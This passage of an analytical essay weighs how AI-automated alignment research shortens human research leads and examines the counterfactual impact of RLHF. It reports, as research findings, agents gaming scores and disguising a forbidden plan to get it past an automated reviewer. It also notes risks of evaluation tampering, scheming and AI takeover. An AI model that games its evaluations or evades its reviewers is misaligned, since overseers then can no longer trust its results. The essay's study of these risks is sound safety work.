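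For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%.

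The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and use that to improve them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the test of general ability, so the agents had little to beat.

The result still matters for a researcher who hopes to be first. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the computing time for training. Once a failure has good benchmarks, the gap may be little longer than the time it takes for somebody to decide to run the agents.

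The agents also did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea. Both groups had first read a survey of the published research, so this result doesn't show that human guidance is dispensable. When the experimenters removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the safety gap instead of 29.4%. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Almost all (98%) of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which built on a human paper from 2023. An early human result can therefore affect what AI systems try long afterwards.

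Such similar agents are also less formidable than their number suggests, because a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same idea.

### When nobody supplies a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide how to answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

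The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

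Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made much the same mistakes on one of the questions, which suggests the fault was not specific to one system. Both companies have since built stronger models, so the experiment is better evidence of which skills AI systems lacked in mid-2026 than of how long they will lack them.

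### What the companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published self-reported figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

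According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own caveats include the risk of relying partly on AI to make these judgements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

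METR's outside assessment in November is more useful for estimating m. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. If alignment research had already sped up by the same 1.9 times as those scores, a five-year gap beginning today would last about 2.6 years.

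Anthropic's staff thought that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered their estimate very weak evidence. If both that figure and an overall speedup of 1.9 times were right, about half of the company's work would still be going at its old pace.

Alignment research may speed up less than other research. In one week in July, Anthropic used only about 6% of its research computing power for safety. However, it called this a conservative estimate, and some safety research needs little computing. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days, so each trial would take days.

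### The work that AI may do last

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments once people know what they are aiming for) from conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it). Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to do a great deal of empirical research fairly soon, but thinks conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual. By that standard, people had already done much of the hardest part before the agents in Anthropic's experiment began.

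In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also treats empirical work as easier to automate than conceptual work, because people can evaluate it more easily. But he doesn't think people have to do all the conceptual work themselves. He proposes using automated empirical researchers to test and improve how people evaluate AI research. For example, these automated researchers could run many experiments on detecting scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims. Better evaluation would then make it safer to hand over conceptual questions to AI systems.

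If this works, conceptual research speeds up later than empirical research. If the delay is two years, S is four years away instead of two, and the five-year gap in the example falls only to 3.65 years.

A reader who replied to the essay on LessWrong was less hopeful, and argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate however hard people try to automate alignment. In the reader's view, developers can eventually judge whether a system is more capable by objective measures such as revenue, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether it is aligned. They can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make a system more capable, whereas a failure of alignment may be permanent. The argument is persuasive for questions such as what it would mean for a system to share human values, but weaker for measurable failures, where the agents have already done well.

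Some theoretical work is not conceptual in this sense. A computer can check a formal proof, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. A researcher trying to prove someone else's conjecture should therefore expect a short gap. An AI system might have found the logical induction procedure quickly once someone had specified what the procedure had to achieve, but choosing that specification was probably harder to automate.

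### Directing and checking the research

A human result may matter more once AI systems can use it, even if its lead is shorter. Suppose a researcher publishes a good test for deception in six months, and nobody else would have produced one for another five years because AI doesn't speed up that kind of work. Suppose also that, for the last three and a half of those years, agents do other research ten times as fast as people. Without the researcher's test, the agents would do the equivalent of 35 years of human research aimed at a worse test. Cotton-Barratt similarly thinks that if empirical research is likely to become abundant, it is more important to specify what that research should measure.

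The benefit of A's test depends on companies adopting it and on the worse test being misleading. If agents using either test would find the same methods, A's test adds little.

An automated result is also useful only if people have good reason to rely on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help, because many alignment questions have no clear test and people judge the answers poorly.

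The gap should therefore run until people can justifiably trust the AI's version. If they need a year longer to check it than they would have needed for A's, the shortened gap of 1.85 years becomes 2.85. A method for checking automated research may be especially valuable because people need it before they can rely on the agents' other findings.

Some AI agents already try to cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a lucky score, but in some, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported. But the experimenters knew which rules they were enforcing, and they warn that a system that tried harder to evade detection could tamper with the evaluation itself.

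### If the danger comes with the speed-up

A system that can do the best alignment research may already be dangerous. Christiano expects AI research to speed up greatly within a year or two and thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

Suppose the alignment deadline falls on the same date as the speed-up, two years from now. A's result, published six months from now, is in time if companies can put it to use within a year and a half. The rival version arrives 2.35 years from now, which is too late. It would also have been too late at human pace, so the speed-up doesn't reduce A's impact.

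If the deadline falls six months after the speed-up, the rival version is ready about eight weeks before the deadline. A's head start no longer matters if companies can adopt the rival version in those eight weeks. So the value of early human work depends on how long AI systems can do good alignment research before they, or systems built with their help, become too dangerous. Carlsmith calls a system that can match the best human alignment researchers an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He thinks there is a real chance of building and using one safely. A pause after such a system appeared would give it more time to do research, which would help everyone but make A's head start less important.

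### Which leads last

If AI speeds up every kind of research, no human result will stay far ahead for long after S. A researcher who believes this should favour work that people can use before S, and tests that people will need to judge the first automated research. A theoretical programme that would take ten years is a poor choice unless its early stages give the AI systems a better starting point.

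If AI speeds up only work with a clear test, it will still close the gap between when one researcher makes a discovery and when another would have made it, for better training methods for measured failures and proofs of stated conjectures. The gap will stay as long as it is at human pace for new concepts and for ways to measure failures that nobody has yet described. The evidence from 2026 fits this second view better, but it comes from a few experiments, and the companies are trying to give the agents the skills they lacked.

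A researcher doesn't have to be confident of the second view to act on it. If there is a 10% chance that AI won't speed up work on the neglected problem, that problem is as good a choice as the popular one. At 50%, the neglected problem is worth seven months on average, while the popular one is still worth three.

However, this comparison counts all twenty years of the lead. If dangerous systems are certain to arrive within five years of publication, only the first five years can matter. A 5% chance of a five-year lead is worth three months in expectation, so the neglected problem is then no better than the popular one, even if AI never speeds up work on it.

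## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: would others have done it anyway?

Alignment researchers developed RLHF, and AI companies then used it to turn language models into products with hundreds of millions of users. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work, thinks RLHF helped safety research and that companies would have adopted it anyway. His critics think RLHF drew billions of dollars into building more powerful AI. The case is unusually useful because both sides argued in public and quantified their claims.

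### From backflips to ChatGPT

The basic idea predates the work in this dispute. In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described TAMER, a system in which a person trains a software agent by rewarding it as it acts. By 2012, researchers in France and Germany were training agents from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. In 2017 he and co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r:

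Chance that the person prefers clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If one clip scores one point higher than another, a person should prefer it 73% of the time. The agent then practises to get high scores from the reward model, which can rate far more attempts than a person could. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but a team led by Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI finished the first one in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in early 2022. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to train a reward model. In the last stage, the model learned to maximise

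Reward − β × log(p ÷ p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage, and β sets the penalty for changing it. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it on 30 November 2022.

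Companies have since changed the method. Anthropic's constitutional AI, published that December, replaces many of the human ratings with ratings by an AI model that follows written principles. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Since 2024, companies have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check.

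### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He had never thought that RLHF would be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper flaws. He worked on the basic version so that he and others could move on to the harder problems.

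He thought the harm was small. RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because a model that only imitates good answers does nearly as well. As RLHF came to matter more, the chance that somebody would build it also rose. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. That would mean he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days" (0.3% of three years is a little over three days).

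Christiano also doubted that holding back would have gained much time. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first, then increase their investment more abruptly when they discover their mistake. He expected this catch-up to cancel most of the delay.

### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown how much RLHF mattered. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. He raised his estimate by half after reading that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

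Christiano thought people were impressed for other reasons. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most of its users had not noticed how good language models had become. They would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the $10 billion would have arrived then anyway, ChatGPT brought it forward by only three and a half months. Christiano suggested measuring the effect this way, by asking how much money arrived earlier and how much earlier it arrived.

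He also objected that if one credited similar sums to the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the existence of OpenAI, and decisions at Google, the total would be many times the amount that anyone invested. Another participant pointed out that credits can add up to more than the whole without any mistake, as with two founders who could not have started a company without each other.

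Christiano then qualified his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and each variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The $10 billion figure was therefore possible, and whether it was right depended on what ChatGPT had changed.

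Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared units. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft, which he estimated at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that. He guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the added investment would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment. Since he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, his figure for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

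### Would imitation have been enough?

Much of the remaining difference depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Two OpenAI models offer a partial comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, while one daily user found a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, comparing it with text-davinci-003 shows what the reinforcement learning added but not the value of the human feedback. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

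As evidence, Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, but the writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that it was trained without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced something too unpleasant to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

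A better test came that May, when researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, which supports Christiano's view. However, it gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts. One of Habryka's readers had predicted this pattern, suggesting that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. A company that fears bad publicity may care more about preventing bad answers when it decides whether to release a chatbot.

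### Who else was building it

Habryka also argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He noted that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though it was actually nearly two and a half years. Even that longer gap shows how long OpenAI took to make a popular product from RLHF, rather than how long a rival would have taken to invent it, because OpenAI already had the method when it released GPT-3.

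At least one company besides OpenAI and Anthropic could do this work. DeepMind published two language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback before ChatGPT was released. In March 2022 it described GopherCite, which answers questions with supporting quotations and learned from people's preferences between answers. In September it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with raters who compared its answers and tried to make it break any of 23 rules.

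But DeepMind was not an independent rival. Irving had moved there from OpenAI and co-wrote both papers. Three of the 2017 paper's authors had also worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of its founders. The same group also connects the best-known early products. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as the applications that brought the method to public attention. Two of the 2017 authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were among Anthropic's founders.

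Academic research provides stronger evidence that others were close. In September 2019, the same month that Irving's team published its first results, Florian Böhm and colleagues, most of them in Darmstadt, published a system for summarising news articles. It learned a reward model from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries and then used reinforcement learning to write better ones. They could have read the 2017 paper, but other researchers in Darmstadt had worked on learning from preferences since at least 2012. Some form of RLHF for language was therefore overdetermined by the end of 2019. This doesn't establish whether anyone else would soon have spent the money to apply it to a very large model.

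Google could afford RLHF but chose another method for LaMDA, a chatbot it described in January 2022. LaMDA generated several replies and used classifiers trained on human ratings to choose among them. This fits Christiano's view that if people had not adopted RLHF, it would have been because cruder alternatives worked as well. But Google had not released LaMDA as a product for the general public when ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to say whether its method would have been good enough.

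Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, as the person who would have replaced him. The podcast listing *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Christiano described him as a reinforcement learning specialist who would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway, and would "pretty obviously" have done this or something as good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, so Habryka was probably right about his motives, but Schulman might still have worked on RLHF.

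Nearly all of Christiano's likely replacements were people with similar concerns. If he alone had worked on something else, Irving or the DeepMind researchers might have caught up within months. If everyone in that circle had worked on something else, a commercial team might have taken years to develop the method. Christiano could therefore have sped up the work by a few days even if the group sped it up by much more, just as each of Parfit's shooters makes no difference although together they kill.

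### The same gap on both sides

If others would have built RLHF soon afterwards, its benefits would also have come soon afterwards. Suppose each year of having RLHF early does 5 units of good by helping alignment research and 3 units of harm by speeding up AI. If rivals are two years behind, the net gain is 4 units, and if they are one month behind, it is about 0.17. A shorter gap makes the net effect smaller but can't make a harmful project beneficial. It would also be inconsistent to use the long gap to count the benefit and the short gap to count the harm.

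Habryka suspected something like this inconsistency. He recalled that people working on RLHF had told him it probably wouldn't happen without them, which made their work sound important. Christiano answered that he had not thought RLHF would never be done without them, only that doing it earlier was valuable.

The same test applies to the critics. If no one else was going to build RLHF for years, as Habryka suggests, then its early development also gave alignment researchers years of extra access to it. The critic who thought Christiano's work made no net difference if others would have done it also called it harmful if they would not have. The second claim doesn't follow, because one still has to compare the harm with the benefit.

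However, the benefit and the harm can occur over different periods. Christiano's team was using RLHF before it mattered commercially, and he thinks others would have built it once it did. Suppose researchers could learn from RLHF starting in 2017, but it would have made no money until 2022, when companies would have developed it anyway. Alignment research would then gain five years with almost no harm. It is therefore consistent to claim a large benefit and a small harm if the two are dated separately.

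Researchers may not have been able to use the five years, which weakens this defence. Christiano had expected debate, and related methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start working with models about the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He says he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He therefore thinks the best argument against his impact is that researchers could have waited for others to do RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models. RLHF was only the first step, and the next had to wait for larger models, so much of the lead was lost before anyone could use it.

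### Do small accelerations compound?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that somebody would eventually have built RLHF, but argues that building it early was still dangerous. It says that before ChatGPT, few people worked at the frontier of machine learning and they were under little commercial pressure, so an obvious improvement could easily go unused. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew of the technique for a few years before companies trained models to use it. If that history is accurate, even a useful idea that is easy to apply can go years without wide use.

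Conjecture also argues that AI progress is roughly exponential for now, so a small push today has large effects later. The push does have a large effect on how capable AI is at a given later date, but the deadline depends on when AI reaches a given level. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 1% today. Ten years later, the difference in capability is about a thousand times as large. But AI reaches every later level only about five days sooner, because capability takes about five days to grow by 1%.

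The argument is stronger if the push also raises the rate of growth. If investor attention makes progress 2% faster from then on, a level of AI that was ten years away arrives about ten weeks sooner. Habryka's worry about a race between Google and Microsoft is about this kind of lasting speedup. Christiano's reply about overhangs suggests the opposite, since he expects early investment to replace some that would have come later.

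Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano does, their accelerations would quickly add up. If a hundred people each bring powerful AI forward by three days, together they bring it forward by ten months. The total could be smaller if some of their work overlaps, or larger if they are one another's most likely replacements, as they seem to have been with RLHF. A researcher who knows that many others will reason the same way should consider the combined effect of all of them going ahead, including the benefits. Ten months of acceleration may be worth accepting if the same hundred people also bring the necessary safety results forward by several years.

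### Days lost and months gained

The deadline formula can include both effects. Suppose A's work brings one alignment result forward from t2 to t1, but also brings the deadline forward by a time d. For A's result, an earlier deadline is the same as being ready d later. Every other alignment result loses the same time without gaining anything, so

Net value = q × V × [F(t2 + a) − F(t1 + a + d)] − Q × V × [F(u + d) − F(u)]

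F still describes what the deadline would have been without A's work. Q is the combined chance that the field's other results would prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen, and u is the date when those results become usable. To keep the formula simple, u is the same for all of them.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any day in the relevant period, one can compare gains and losses in days. Suppose early RLHF brings research on debate forward by six months, or 180 days, and moves the deadline three days closer. Debate then gains 177 days, and all other research loses three. If the other results together are twenty times as likely as debate to prevent a disaster, their loss counts as 60 days, and the work is clearly worthwhile. If the deadline instead moves six weeks closer, the middle of the range implied by Habryka's figures, debate gains 138 days and the loss to other research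 counts as 840.

The work breaks even when the research it speeds up provides a share d ÷ (t2 − t1) of the field's whole chance of preventing a disaster:

| Deadline moves closer by | Share needed if that research gains six months | Share needed if it gains one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.7% | 10% |
| 2 weeks | 8% | 47% |
| 6 weeks | 23% | No share is enough |

If RLHF did a few days of harm, as Christiano estimates, it needs to have helped only a small part of the field to outweigh this. If Habryka's estimate is right, RLHF must have given a substantial lead to some of the most promising work in alignment. The last column matters because Christiano concedes that the next steps had to wait for larger models. If a lead of several years shrank to a month, RLHF must have helped a tenth of what the field can achieve to outweigh even Christiano's estimate of the harm.

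The formula may overstate the harm, since some safety research depends on having more capable models to study. If those models arrive three days sooner, that research can also finish three days sooner, so no time is lost. Christiano expects most effective safety work to depend on such models. He also points out that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then meant losing little safety work.

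Soares considers this reply in *a note about differential technological development*, where he distinguishes serial from parallel research. In a dialogue there, a capabilities researcher argues that even if few calendar years remain near the end, they will contain many more researcher-years, because the best minds will take up alignment once they have a misaligned system to study. Soares doubts much time will be left by then, because several groups may make the same discoveries at once, companies will probably publish most of the crucial ideas before they think of keeping them secret, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to go on. If alignment needs a long sequence of steps that can't be sped up, a week in 2018 was worth as much as any later week, no matter how few people were working on the problem then.

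### What would settle it

Internal records from Google, Meta and other companies would be the best evidence of how much later others would have applied RLHF to large language models. They could show whether anyone without a safety motive proposed it between 2019 and 2022 and, if so, why managers rejected or delayed it. If a team was about to start, the delay would probably have been about a year. Published papers can't show this, because researchers who are beaten to a result seldom announce what they had planned.

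It is easier to find out how quickly others copied ChatGPT, but less useful. Meta released Llama 2, with a chat version trained by RLHF, in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. This suggests that the engineering was not a major obstacle, but it doesn't show how long Meta would have taken to decide that RLHF was worth the cost if OpenAI hadn't already shown that it was.

To learn how much RLHF added to ChatGPT, a company could randomly assign users of the same free website to three versions of the same model. The first would be trained only to imitate good answers, the second would also use human ratings to choose among its replies, and the third would have full RLHF. If users returned to all three equally often, and embarrassing answers were about equally rare in each, Habryka's estimate would be much too high. Companies routinely run experiments like this but seldom publish them,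 and no experiment could repeat the public's first encounter with a capable chatbot.

Microsoft's and Google's investment plans would help show how much earlier they spent money because of ChatGPT. If they had committed most of their 2023 spending before ChatGPT, or would have done so once they saw GPT-4, ChatGPT brought that spending forward by months at most. If they approved large projects in direct response to ChatGPT and kept expanding them, its effect on the deadline could have lasted well beyond GPT-4's release.

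The benefit needs the same scrutiny, though critics have questioned it less often. One could list the alignment results that required a working RLHF system and ask when each would otherwise have appeared. Two likely candidates are OpenAI's finding that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and its measurements of how a model gets worse when it is optimized too heavily against its reward model. Both came out in 2022, three years after RLHF was first applied to language models. If the other results took about as long to appear, alignment researchers got little from those three years that they could not have had by starting later.
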